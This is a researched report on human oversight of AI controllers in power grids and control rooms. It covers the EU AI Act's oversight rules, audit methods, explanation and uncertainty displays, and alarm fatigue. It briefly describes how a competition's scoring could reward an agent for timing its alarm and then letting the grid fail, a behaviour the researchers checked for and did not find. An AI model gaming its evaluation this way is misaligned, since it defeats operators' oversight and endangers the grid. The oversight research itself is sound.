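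In a similar experiment with firefighters, *Wearable Biomonitoring Platform for the Assessment of Stress* found hardly any change in reaction time. Average reported stress rose from 3.3 to 5.4 during the stress test, but the median reaction time was 0.482 seconds before the test and 0.486 seconds after. A stressed operator may therefore perform as well as an unstressed one, so even an accurate stress detector would not show whether someone is about to miss a fault.

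There is little evidence of how accurate the module is. The guide gives no accuracy figures, and the developers' test data are private. The real-time program comes with an example file that users have to replace with a live signal. In April, INESC TEC (2026), the Portuguese institute that leads AI4REALNET, still described the module as under development. No test of the module on operators supervising an AI controller seems to be public.

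Even a fairly good detector would often be wrong. Suppose an operator is stressed for 48 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and a monitor correctly classifies 70 per cent of both stressed and calm minutes. It would flag about 34 stressed minutes and 130 calm ones, so about four in five flags would be false. If each flag changed the controller's autonomy without telling the operator, the operator would repeatedly lose track of which tasks the controller was handling. The module's personal models may do better than 70 per cent, but the interface should still announce any change in autonomy and let the operator refuse it.

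Monitoring operators' heart activity also raises a privacy problem. At a workshop that INESC TEC held with psychologists and the German railway company Deutsche Bahn, participants warned of surveillance and the misuse of performance data. A manager could use stress scores to decide who gets promoted, and heart recordings can reveal illness. At a minimum, an employer should keep the data out of staff appraisals, delete the raw signal quickly and let operators decline monitoring without penalty.

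The law is not entirely clear either. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, note that the Act allows systems to infer physical states such as fatigue, and ask what happens if the fatigue is a symptom of depression. Stress is at least as hard to classify. The module's protocol includes an anxiety questionnaire, which makes its stress estimate resemble an inference about emotion, though its developers could argue that it serves safety.

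### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers (the companies that develop AI systems) to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The design must include "appropriate human-machine interface tools". The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

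The people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The last requirement can be hard to meet for an AI controller. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (2025), a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a seminar at the German computer science centre Schloss Dagstuhl, describes a group that discussed self-driving cars and asked whether a safe state always exists. A power grid operator can stop the controller, but the current keeps flowing, and an overload the controller was about to relieve will get worse unless someone takes over.

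Article 14 sets no limit on cognitive load, no minimum share of faults that operators must catch and no maximum response time. A separate article requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 does not cover every AI controller in this field. Annex III of the Act lists AI systems that serve as safety components in the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating, in road traffic, and in critical digital infrastructure. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed "safety component" to mean a component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. According to the regulation's introduction, systems meant solely for user assistance, performance optimisation or automation do not have a safety function.

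A controller that switches breakers to prevent overloads would probably qualify. A tool that only suggests cheaper generation plans might not, unless its failure could endanger someone. The status of a recommender such as GridOptions is hard to predict because it falls between these cases, helping to relieve congestion but leaving every action to the operator.

Railways and air traffic control are not on that list. The Act largely leaves rail and aviation products to their own sectors' rules, which are supposed to include corresponding requirements over time. For aviation, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes the detailed rules. Article 14 also doesn't apply to an ordinary software agent that edits code or pays invoices, unless someone uses it for one of the listed high-risk purposes.

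These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, including those for power grids, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products. A design lawfully on the market before the relevant date can generally stay in use without meeting the new duties until its provider changes it significantly, so an old interface could remain in a control room for years.

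The delay is partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Companies that follow such a standard can presume they comply with the matching part of the Act, but no standard yet covers human oversight.

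### Checklists and practical tests

Without a standard, an auditor has to decide what counts as evidence of effective oversight. Langer, Lazar and Baum compare checklists with empirical tests. With a checklist, the auditor confirms that certain measures exist, such as training, a warning about overreliance and a stop button. In an empirical test, operators supervise the system for a set time, and the auditor records whether they detect its errors and override them correctly.

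For a grid controller, the two approaches might look like this:

| Requirement | Checklist item | Empirical test |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the limits | The operator has completed the training | The operator predicts in which of 20 situations the controller will fail |
| Be aware of overreliance | The operator has received a warning about it | The auditor plants faulty recommendations and counts how many the operator accepts |
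| Override | The screen has an override button | The operator's replacement takes effect before the deadline |
| Stop safely | The screen has a stop button | The controller starts no new action, and the operator keeps the grid within its limits |

Checklists take little effort to use, and auditors can apply the same one to many companies. But an organisation can meet every item and still have poor oversight. EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Advisers had the authority to override it, so the system would have passed a check for that. But the advisers were overworked and had too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

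Empirical tests can reveal such problems, but they are expensive and require people who know how to run experiments. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that results from one workplace may not apply to another. The organisation may also have to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. Small samples make the results imprecise. An operator who catches 16 of 20 planted faults has a hit rate of 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 58 to 92 per cent, too wide to show whether the operator meets an 80 per cent standard.

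Nobody has set such a standard, and researchers can't derive one from data alone. A group of lawyers at the Dagstuhl seminar concluded that deciding how much oversight is sufficient requires a value judgement. Langer, Lazar and Baum add that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that it did its best. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring companies to state their target hit rate, false override rate and response time before the test.

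The evaluation group at the seminar recommended comparing different interfaces and measuring how the AI performs with and without human oversight. The second comparison is especially useful because it can show that oversight makes performance worse. The group also proposed recording operators' knowledge, motivation and cognitive load, how long they take to resolve a problem, and whether they follow the agreed procedure. These measures help explain a poor result, but good scores on them would not show that operators catch faults.

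The EDPS wants regular external audits that cover people as well as software. Auditors should examine how far operators depend on the system's output, whether they have enough time and information, and whether their organisation encourages them to disagree. The EDPS also describes a way to test operators during normal work. Airport security software can insert fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tell screeners immediately whether they caught them.

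A grid company could plant faulty recommendations in the same way, as long as the software blocks any that the operator accepts. This would measure the hit rate on real shifts instead of on a test day. The company would still need to review a sample of ordinary decisions to estimate the false override rate. It would also have to avoid planting faults during emergencies, when operators can't spare the time to deal with them.

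Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, using a test when a checklist doesn't give a clear answer. This seems too lenient for AI controllers that can cause a blackout, because a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong. A checklist can establish that a stop button exists, but the organisation should test whether operators can catch a faulty decision in time, even if every box is ticked.

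## How recommendations and explanations are shown

What the screen shows alongside a faulty decision affects whether operators catch it in time. In the overloaded-line example, the AI controller proposes to reroute power through substation North at 16:00, and the operator could move 30 MW of generation instead. An interface can present this decision in at least four ways, each of which gives the operator different work and makes different mistakes easy to make.

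| Display | What it could show at 16:00 | What the operator has to do | Mistakes it makes easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | "Reroute power through substation North" | Judge the action from their own knowledge and think of alternatives unaided | Accepting a bad action because no drawback is visible, or rejecting a good one because no reason is |
| Recommendation with reasons | The same, plus "line 12 will reach 112% without action; switching costs almost nothing" | Check that the reasons are true and that they are enough | Taking a plausible reason for proof, or forgetting to look for alternatives |
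| Options with evidence | Switching and the 30 MW change, with points for and against each | Weigh the evidence and choose | Skipping the evidence, counting points instead of weighing them, or assuming the best action is on the list |
| What-if comparison | A simulated peak of 97% after switching and 92% after the 30 MW change | Decide what to simulate and for how long, then judge the results | Trusting a wrong simulation, or comparing only the quantity on display |

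Both reasons for switching in the second row are true, but the row omits that switching leaves only three points of margin. A list of reasons for an action can be accurate and still leave out the best argument against it.

The last two displays work well together, because evidence explains why an option might fail and a simulation estimates what would happen if it did. TRACE-RL relies on the operator to think of the alternatives, whereas *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes a demonstration in which the agent finds them. When the grid leaves its safe range, the agent searches for several switching actions that would relieve the congestion and shows how each would probably turn out. It also considers whether the grid could then survive losing a single element.

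### Evaluative AI

Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, proposed a version of the third display in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). In his "evaluative AI", the system can filter out unlikely options but does not have to make a recommendation. The user picks an option to examine and asks for the evidence for and against it. Miller wants people to rely on the evidence instead of a recommendation, which should reduce both overreliance and underreliance.

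Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned this into a calculation. The weight of a piece of evidence x for a hypothesis h is

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose the hypothesis is that the switching will fail to prevent an overload, which happens on one evening in five. Forecasters have raised the wind forecast twice today. In past records, two such rises came on 60 per cent of the evenings when switching failed and on 20 per cent of the other evenings, so the weight is log 3 = 1.10. The neighbouring line is lightly loaded, which was true on 30 per cent of the evenings when switching failed and 60 per cent of the others, so the weight is log 0.5 = −0.69. The weights add up to 0.41, so the odds of failure are multiplied by 1.5 and the chance rises from 20 to 27 per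 cent.

Adding the weights is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis. If the screen also listed "wind farm output is rising", adding its weight would partly count the same wind twice. Le and colleagues suggest that users discount evidence they know to be irrelevant, but this helps only if they recognise it as irrelevant.

Three experiments have tested displays of this kind on members of the public, with conflicting results. Le and colleagues asked people to judge whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction with the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but no prediction, and a third saw evidence for all three prices and no prediction. The third group judged more accurately than the other two. It showed less overreliance than the group that saw the prediction, but slightly more underreliance.

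*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Some got no help, and the others used one of four displays. The error score in the table is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

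| Display | Error score | Seconds per decision | Reported load (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 | 0.26 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 | 0.28 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 | 0.29 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 | 0.27 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 | 0.28 |

Error scores and reported load did not differ significantly between the groups. The three groups with evidence were significantly slower than the other two. In the evaluative group, only 57 of 91 people opened the evidence for every decision. People with any AI help also mentioned fewer of the individual's characteristics when explaining their decisions (1.6 to 2.0 on average, against 3.1 without AI), which may mean that they left some of the thinking to the AI.

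One likely reason for the null result is that the AI, with an error score of 0.178, was not much better than unaided people, so even perfect use of its output could not have helped much. Another possible reason is that Kornowicz's evaluative group had to click to see the evidence, whereas Le and colleagues showed theirs automatically. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because Kornowicz's "evidence only" group saw everything at once and did not do significantly better either.

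The third experiment suggests that a display can change the kind of mistakes people make without changing how many they make. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people decide whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Simulated AI help was right 70 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between displays, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present.

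Benk and Miller used the threshold c from signal detection theory to measure people's reluctance to say that a theme is present, not their reluctance to override the AI. The baseline was high, at 1.16. A bare recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation and uncertainty cues lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by only 0.09, which was not significant. People who knew more about the subject were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their threshold was no different.

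If d′ is 1, a fall of 0.34 means that a person recognises 37 per cent of the real themes instead of 25, and wrongly accepts 9 per cent of the false ones instead of 5. This is not obviously worse, since people without AI were rejecting most of the real themes. But adding an explanation to a screen can shift the balance between the two errors, which matters to an organisation that cares much more about one than the other. People also took 48.5 seconds per decision with the display that showed evidence and no recommendation, against 28.9 with the recommendation alone.

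### GridOptions at TenneT

*GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes GridOptions, a tool that gives operators in a working control room several options with supporting evidence. It proposes switching plans to relieve congestion later the same day or on the next. Switching costs little, but operators use it less than they could because the number of possible combinations is enormous. The tool uses "quality-diversity" optimisation, which searches for several good plans that differ from one another instead of a single best one, because five nearly identical plans would not give an operator a real choice. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that results from the tool show even simple switching strategies could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20 per cent.

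*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes how power grid operators use one such tool. An operator first looks at the default strategy, finds the hours with congestion and opens a table showing which parts of the grid are overloaded and by how much. The operator then adds the tool's proposed strategies to the overview, picks the most promising and checks it in the same kind of table. Finally, the operator can view a drawing of the substation with the exact switching actions. Operators sometimes skipped the drawing because they already knew the actions. That is reasonable for a familiar plan, but the drawing is where they would notice an unexpected switch.

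Viebahn and colleagues describe GridOptions as a form of evaluative AI that reduces overreliance and underreliance. Unlike Miller's proposal for evaluative AI, GridOptions selects the plans itself. Koster's thesis describes the tool's communication with operators as one-directional, so an operator with another idea has to test it elsewhere.

All eight senior operators who use GridOptions took part in the evaluation. None failed any of the 11 small tasks, although four needed some help. Their average trust score was 69 out of 100. Three operators then did broader tasks and gave the tool average scores of 0 out of 100 for workload and 92 for usability.

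These scores are encouraging for usability but are very weak evidence about oversight. Two of the three operators who rated workload were included because they had done best on the earlier tasks, and the lead author also led the work on the tool. More importantly, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, the test never included a situation in which the tool's options were poor. An operator who accepted the top plan every time would have looked just as good as one who examined them all. TenneT could test whether operators catch bad options by planting a set of plans that all overload a neighbouring line and counting how many operators reject the whole set. Until someone does this, the claim that GridOptions reduces overreliance is based on its design and remains untested.

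### A control-room experiment with and without AI suggestions

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues; preprint 2024, journal issue 2025) contains the most detailed comparison in a simulated control room. In the study, 47 chemical engineering graduate students (the reported group sizes, 23 and 25, add up to 48) supervised a simulated formaldehyde plant.

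Both groups had an alarm list and written procedures on screen. One group also had a box of AI suggestions. It showed the cause of a problem, sometimes before the alarm sounded, and a short version of the procedure. When the participant had to adjust a control by hand, the box showed the exact setting. It blinked whenever the advice changed.

Participants worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each. In the first, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a slow backup while maintaining the tank's pressure. The third began with a fault in the heat recovery section that the participant could not fix from the control room. While a colleague dealt with it on site, the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating during a flood of alarms.

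| Measure | Group with AI suggestions, compared with the group without |
|---|---|
| Time to react, respond and recover | Shorter |
| Accuracy (how closely actions matched the written procedure) | Higher overall, but it fell during the alarm flood |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | Lower overall, but it rose during the alarm flood |
| Situation awareness (two questionnaires) | Lower |
| Final condition of the plant | Nearly the same |

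Abbas and colleagues state in their abstract and conclusion that situation awareness improved with AI, but in their results and discussion they report lower scores on both measures. The results are the better guide because they describe the actual scores. The eye-tracking data also fit the lower scores, since participants with AI looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures. However, across both groups, people who faced more alarms also tended to score higher on one of the awareness measures, so the AI group's lower score could partly reflect having fewer alarms.

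The result from the alarm flood matters most for a control room, because that is when an operator would most want help. The right setting for the reactor kept changing, so participants had to keep adjusting the control while dealing with other alarms. Abbas and colleagues conclude that when a situation becomes too complex for people to follow the advice precisely, the system should either take over or leave the operator to handle the problem manually.

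The experiment has two large gaps. Abbas and colleagues compare the groups on charts of rescaled averages and report significance tests only for correlations between measures, so readers can't easily judge how big or reliable the group differences are. They also treated the AI's advice as optimal throughout, so someone who copied every suggestion without thinking would have been fast and accurate. The experiment can therefore show that good advice saves time, but not whether people would notice bad advice.

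The observations about individuals come from a handful of people. Participants who knew the industry better tended to prefer the written procedures, and the least experienced relied on the AI. One participant ignored the AI's suggestions and lost control of the plant, but still gave the AI a higher trust rating than a more successful participant who had followed them. Abbas and colleagues think the participant who ignored the advice realised that it would have worked.

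### How far other trials agree

In most other trials, AI suggestions also made work feel easier. In a 2012 experiment that Abbas and colleagues summarise, 32 graduate students used a system to identify the right procedure for a fault in a nuclear power plant. The system cut their errors and decision time by a quarter each and reduced their mental workload. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), participants used drones to assess casualties in a simulated disaster and rated their workload lower on all three scales when they had AI help. The operators who rated GridOptions reported no workload.

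There is much less evidence on detection. In the air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, students were slower to resolve missed conflicts when the automation did more of the work. Together with the lower awareness scores in the formaldehyde plant, this suggests that making the work easier can leave operators less aware of the situation. The evidence is tentative because the plant study measured awareness without faulty advice, and the air traffic experiment compared two degrees of automation rather than two ways of displaying a recommendation. No comparable 2025 or 2026 trial with railway dispatchers seems to be public.

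### An AI that models the user's own choices

A display can also compare an operator's decision with their past behaviour. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call this "mirroring" and think it could make people aware of their biases. The Cognitive Shadow, a prototype assistant, learns how a particular person makes decisions and alerts them when a new decision doesn't fit the pattern, which may be a sign of distraction or fatigue.

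To do this, the assistant has to learn where a person's preferences change. *Inverse Counterfactual for AI-Assisted Decision Support* (Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues, 2025) tested a new way of teaching it this. The participants were 44 students and staff at a Canadian university, not pilots. In each case they had to get an aircraft past bad weather by staying on course, going around either side, or flying over it. They had to avoid the worst of the storm and stay within the available fuel, but could otherwise decide how to trade fuel against distance from the weather.

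Each participant first made 130 ordinary decisions. In the next 20 cases, they also named their second-best option and changed one feature of the situation until they preferred that option. For example, someone who had chosen to pass a storm on the left might reduce the fuel needed to fly over it until flying over became the better choice. The edited case should lie just past the point where the participant's preference changes, so the assistant can learn where that point is. The assistant learned from these edited cases for half the participants and from the 20 original choices for the other half.

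In 20 further cases, the assistant trained on edited cases matched 59 per cent of participants' first choices, against 72 per cent for the assistant trained in the ordinary way. Some of that gap may come from differences between the two groups. When Ramon Alaman and colleagues built both kinds of model for every participant, the models trained on edited cases still did slightly worse (64 against 67 per cent), but the difference was not significant.

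The method worked better for people who made small edits, and their final choices also matched the assistant's advice more often. Most people found it hard to make an edit close to their own dividing line. Ramon Alaman and colleagues plan to have the AI propose the edited cases and ask people to confirm them, which seems easier.

When the assistant disagreed with a participant's first choice, the participant saw its recommendation and could switch. Agreement then rose to 86 per cent in the ordinary group and 72 per cent in the other. People in the ordinary group therefore switched to the assistant's choice in about half of disagreements. Nobody measured whether the new choices were better. An assistant that copies a person's habits can catch a slip, but it will also confirm any mistake the person makes consistently.

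### Questions in plain language

A what-if comparison takes some skill to set up, and software can now do part of that work. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, present a program that takes a typed question about a learned controller, chooses a suitable analysis, runs it, and returns charts with a written explanation. It answers several kinds of question:

- *Why did the controller do that?* The program estimates how much each measurement contributed to the action.
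- *What does it expect to happen?* The program simulates the future and splits the expected reward by goal and over time.
- *What if it did something else?* The user can name an action, describe a style such as "more conservative", or ask for a completely different rule.

For the last kind of question, one language model writes the new rule as code, a second model checks that it matches the request, and a third helps correct errors. The simulation runs with the new rule for the period the user asked about, and then the original controller takes over again.

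Requests about style show how easily a question can change its meaning on the way to the simulator. TalkToAgent turns "conservative" into a smoothing formula:

new actionₜ = new actionₜ₋₁ + α × (original actionₜ − new actionₜ₋₁)

With α = 0.3, the new action moves 30 per cent of the way towards the original at each step. If the controller raised a pump from 2 to 6 volts at once, the conservative version would go to 3.2, then 4.0, then 4.6. Smoothing is a sensible way to interpret "conservative" for a water pump. But a grid operator who asks for a more conservative response to an overload probably wants a larger safety margin, and smoothing would relieve the line more slowly. The answer would look fluent and precise but would not address the operator's request.

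Kim and colleagues tested the program on a simulated system of four connected water tanks. They wrote 90 example questions and checked whether the program chose the right type of analysis. It did so 97.5 per cent of the time with GPT-4.1 and a few worked examples, and 85 per cent of the time with the smallest model they tried and no examples. They also made ten requests for new control rules and repeated the test seven times. The model that helps to correct errors greatly reduced the number of failures.

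No operators took part in this work; Kim and colleagues assessed the explanations themselves, using a few examples. In one, they asked for the "opposite" pump behaviour to stop the level in one tank from briefly moving the wrong way. The program reported that this fixed the problem in that tank but worsened it in another and reduced overall performance. An explanation like that could help an operator, but the tests don't show whether people understand such answers, ask the right questions or notice when the program has misinterpreted a question. As a simple precaution, the program could restate each question before answering it, for instance "Simulated: no switching from 16:00 to 16:30, then the AI controller resumes."

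### Does more transparency help?

Research on people who make decisions with AI gives little support for the general rule that explanations help operators detect more errors, which is usually why designers add them. Le and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that people are more likely to accept a recommendation that comes with an explanation, whether or not the recommendation is correct. Explanations therefore improve results when the AI is right and worsen them when it is wrong. In signal detection terms, they make people less willing to override the AI but no better at telling good advice from bad.

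The effect of explanations on cognitive load is less clear. Kornowicz cites several studies in which explanations increased load or slowed people down, but found only that they slowed participants, with no increase in load. Participants made only four decisions, though. An extra 15 seconds per decision would add up to 15 minutes over a shift with 60 decisions.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in tutoring, found that explanations improved performance under certain conditions, particularly for novices. Kornowicz lists experiments in which explanations improved decisions and others in which they made no difference. These studies used different tasks, explanations and AI systems, and mostly tested members of the public, so they don't establish what an experienced operator needs.

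An explanation is more useful when it gives the operator something to check. An operator can compare "Line 12 will reach 112 per cent by 16:40" with the forecast, which can expose an error. "The load on line 12 contributed most to this choice" may describe the controller accurately, but it doesn't help the operator decide whether the choice is right, and mostly makes the recommendation seem well thought out.

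The TenneT operators wanted different amounts of transparency, which supports letting people open details when they need them. But more than a third of Kornowicz's evaluative group did not open the evidence every time. The main screen should therefore show anything that could reverse the decision, such as a second power line close to its limit, and operators can click to see the rest.

### Showing uncertainty

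*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, describes two ways to reduce overreliance. One is to get people to consider the evidence for themselves. The other is to help them understand how reliable the AI is, by giving explanations or stating its certainty in numbers or words. A word such as "likely" is quick to read, but one operator may take it to mean 60 per cent and another 90 per cent.

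The experiments do not isolate the effect of showing uncertainty. In Benk and Miller's study, the display that shifted the threshold most combined an explanation with uncertainty cues, so either could have caused the shift. In Kornowicz's, even the plain recommendation was a probability ("The AI suggests a probability of x%"). The group that saw it had the best average score, but the difference was not significant.

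Uncertainty can also determine what the system recommends. Kornowicz describes an experiment in which people classified images more accurately when they saw a set of likely answers. The sets came from conformal prediction, which makes each set large enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent, so a larger set signals a harder case. In another experiment, people saw the recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be right, and they relied on it less blindly. Abbas and colleagues built a similar safeguard into their suggestion box. A learned controller calculated an exact setting, and a separate model built from expert knowledge gave a range. If the setting fell outside the range, the participant saw only the range.

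A confidence figure also needs to name the event it refers to. "90 per cent confident" next to the switching could mean that switching is probably the best action, that it will probably prevent an overload, or merely that the controller's calculation strongly favoured it. An operator deciding about line 12 needs the chance of an overload. With the figures from the simulations that allowed for random demand, a compact display could look like this:

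```
                      Switching       30 MW change
Average peak          97%             92%
Chance of overload    38 in 100       21 in 100
Takes effect          16:05           16:20
Cost for one hour     almost none     €3,000
Not included          repair crews; errors in the grid model
```

The last row matters because the chances of overload account only for uncertain demand. The company would also have to check the figures against what actually happened. Lines should overload on roughly 21 of every 100 evenings with that forecast. Overloads that operators prevent never appear in the records, so most of these checks would have to use evenings when operators carried out the simulated action and changed nothing else.

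## How alarms and approval requests direct attention

A what-if comparison helps only if the operator knows which decision to question. An AI controller that acts every five minutes makes 96 decisions in an eight-hour shift, and no operator will simulate alternatives to all of them. Control rooms and agent software direct the operator's attention in three ways.

An alarm about the controlled system reports a physical fact, such as line 12 reaching 104 per cent of its limit, but not whether the AI controller is already dealing with the overload. A warning about the controller provides that information, for example when the controller has searched its own simulations and found no action that clears the overload. An approval request holds an action until a person answers. The type of action, such as any switching at a substation, usually triggers the request, so most requests concern actions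 with nothing wrong with them.

A bad decision can still get past all of these. If the controller opens the wrong breaker with high confidence, and the company has classed that breaker as routine, the operator gets no alert until another line overloads.

### Why a good detector can raise mostly false alarms

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 decisions, of which 10 are faulty. It catches 9 of the 10 faults and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the 990 sound decisions, which is about 49. The operator gets about 58 alarms, and only 15 per cent are real. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the operator gets about 19 alarms, and 48 per cent are real.

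In general, if p is the share of decisions that are faulty, H the detector's hit rate and F its false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are real = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

| Faulty decisions per 1,000 | False-alarm rate | Alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 58 | 15% |
| 10 | 1% | 19 | 48% |
| 1 | 5% | 51 | 2% |
| 1 | 1% | 11 | 8% |

In the last two rows, the developers improve the controller but leave the detector unchanged. Faults become rarer, so the operator has less reason to believe any given alarm.

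An operator who investigates all 58 alarms will find nothing wrong about 49 times. At six minutes each, the checks take almost six hours, compared with less than two hours for 19 alarms. The operator will probably start to skim, which is fairly sensible for any single alarm because it is probably false. But an operator who properly checks only half of the alarms will catch four or five of the ten faults, even though the detector flagged nine. The operator would catch more faults with a less sensitive detector that flags seven faults and raises 17 alarms in total, if they checked every alarm.

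Operators can also trust the alarms too much. One fault in ten produces no alarm, so an operator who takes the absence of an alarm as proof of safety will miss it. The operator has little hope of finding that fault by hand, because it is one of about 940 decisions without an alarm.

Beyond this arithmetic, how quickly real operators lose trust will also depend on how serious a missed fault is and how long a check takes. Designers can shorten the check by putting the evidence in the alarm. An operator can dismiss "line 14 will reach 101% if the wind rises as forecast" in seconds after looking at the latest forecast, whereas "anomalous decision, score 0.83" doesn't identify anything to check.

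### A controller that warns of its own failure

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 competition with 100 participants, in which an agent had to warn the operator before the agent lost control of a power grid. Each agent ran a simulated grid through 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps, while an automated opponent disconnected a line about once a day. When an agent had low confidence in its own actions, it was supposed to send an alarm naming one of three regions of the grid.

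The operator was represented only by a number, the "attention budget", which had a maximum of 3. Each alarm reduced the budget by 1, and it recovered by 1.5 per day, so an agent that had used it all had to wait 16 hours before it could send another alarm.

An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout. Later than that, the operator would have no time to study the problem, and earlier alarms were too unspecific to be useful. The ideal was 35 minutes. If d is the number of minutes by which an alarm missed that ideal, the score was

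100 × [1 − (d/25)²] × r

where r was 1 for the right region and 0.67 for a wrong one. (The paper prints the formula without the square, but the scores it lists fit only with it.) An alarm 20 minutes ahead therefore earned 64 points in the right region and 43 in a wrong one. An agent that got through the week without a blackout received 100 points, and one that blacked out without a valid alarm lost 200. The alarm score made up 30 per cent of the total, and the cost of running the grid the rest.

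This scoring could reward an agent for sending an alarm and then letting the grid fail at the right time. Marot and colleagues looked for this behavior in the failures of the two best agents and saw no sign of it.

The winning agent kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks and sent a valid alarm before 5 of its 8 blackouts. The runner-up sent a valid alarm before 4 of its 8. For the winner's other three blackouts, its best-timed alarm came only ten minutes ahead. The listed scores imply that only one of its five valid alarms identified the right region.

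The winner sent 0.63 alarms per day, or about 80 over the roughly 132 days it ran, and announced five blackouts in time. Some of the other alarms may have marked real danger that the agent then escaped, but an operator who stopped other work for each alarm would have seen no blackout about 15 times out of 16. Early alarms could also use up the budget, as in one week when the runner-up sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout and had no budget left for a valid one.

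Further tests show why it is hard to predict when a capable controller will fail. A simple rule raised an alarm whenever one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave a successful alarm in 14 of 24 scenarios when paired with an agent that never acted, but in only 10 when paired with an expert agent. Simulating the loss of further lines in advance raised these figures to 21 and 13. The expert agent could clear many of the overloads, so an overload was no longer a good sign of coming failure, and the needless alarms used up the budget. The competition's winner instead looked for a sequence of up to four actions that would relieve the overload, and sent an alarm only if it found none.

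Marot and colleagues concluded that even the two best agents were not yet trustworthy enough, and suggested training a separate model to decide when to send alarms. No human operators took part in the competition, so it didn't test whether they would act on the warnings. AI4REALNET has since taken up failure prediction, and Bessa's presentation of AINETUS lists functions that warn when a controller is likely to fail. It is still unclear how early or accurately these functions warn, or how operators respond.

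### Hypervision

Even correct alarms can overwhelm an operator when one event sets off several. If the wind picks up faster than forecast, the operator may get an overload alarm for line 12, a forecast deviation, a warning that the grid would not survive the loss of line 14, and a message that the AI controller has low confidence, each in a different tool. The operator then has to work out that all four have the same cause.

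Hypervision, the single task-based interface that Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose for AI4REALNET, would do this grouping for the operator. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, set out the idea in detail. They think operators can link the information from up to about ten applications themselves, but not from more. In their design, software merges related alarms into a task that contains the problem, its priority, the time left, its causes, the people involved and the available actions with their expected effects. For the overloaded line, with invented details, the top of the list could look like this:

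```
1  Relieve line 12                       4 alarms
   Cause:    wind above forecast
   Options:  30 MW change (decide by 16:10)
             switching at North (decide by 16:25)
   With:     desk 2

2  Reconnect line 7 after maintenance    1 alarm
   Decide by 17:30
```

Alarms should be ordered by how long the operator has left to decide, which can differ from how soon the trouble will arrive. Marot and colleagues give the example of an operator who sees two forecast problems at 7:00. One could occur in area 2 at 8:30, and the only remedy is a preventive action that the operator must take within a couple of minutes. The other could occur in area 1 at 9:00, with three remedies available. The operator should look at area 2 immediately and can leave area 1 for later. By 8:00 the forecast no longer shows the problem in area 1, so waiting was the right choice.

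Automatic ranking can itself cause operators to miss alarms. If the software wrongly files an alarm about line 20 under "Relieve line 12", the operator may never read it. Marot and colleagues therefore want operators to be able to create, edit and reorder tasks. Keeping the original alarms one click away would also help. If 85 per cent of the alarms are false, however, Hypervision's list will be tidier but still consist largely of false problems. The paper is a design proposal and includes no test with operators.

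### How often people approve an agent's requests

Developers of software agents have much more data than grid companies on how people respond to requests, because their users answer so many. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97 per cent.

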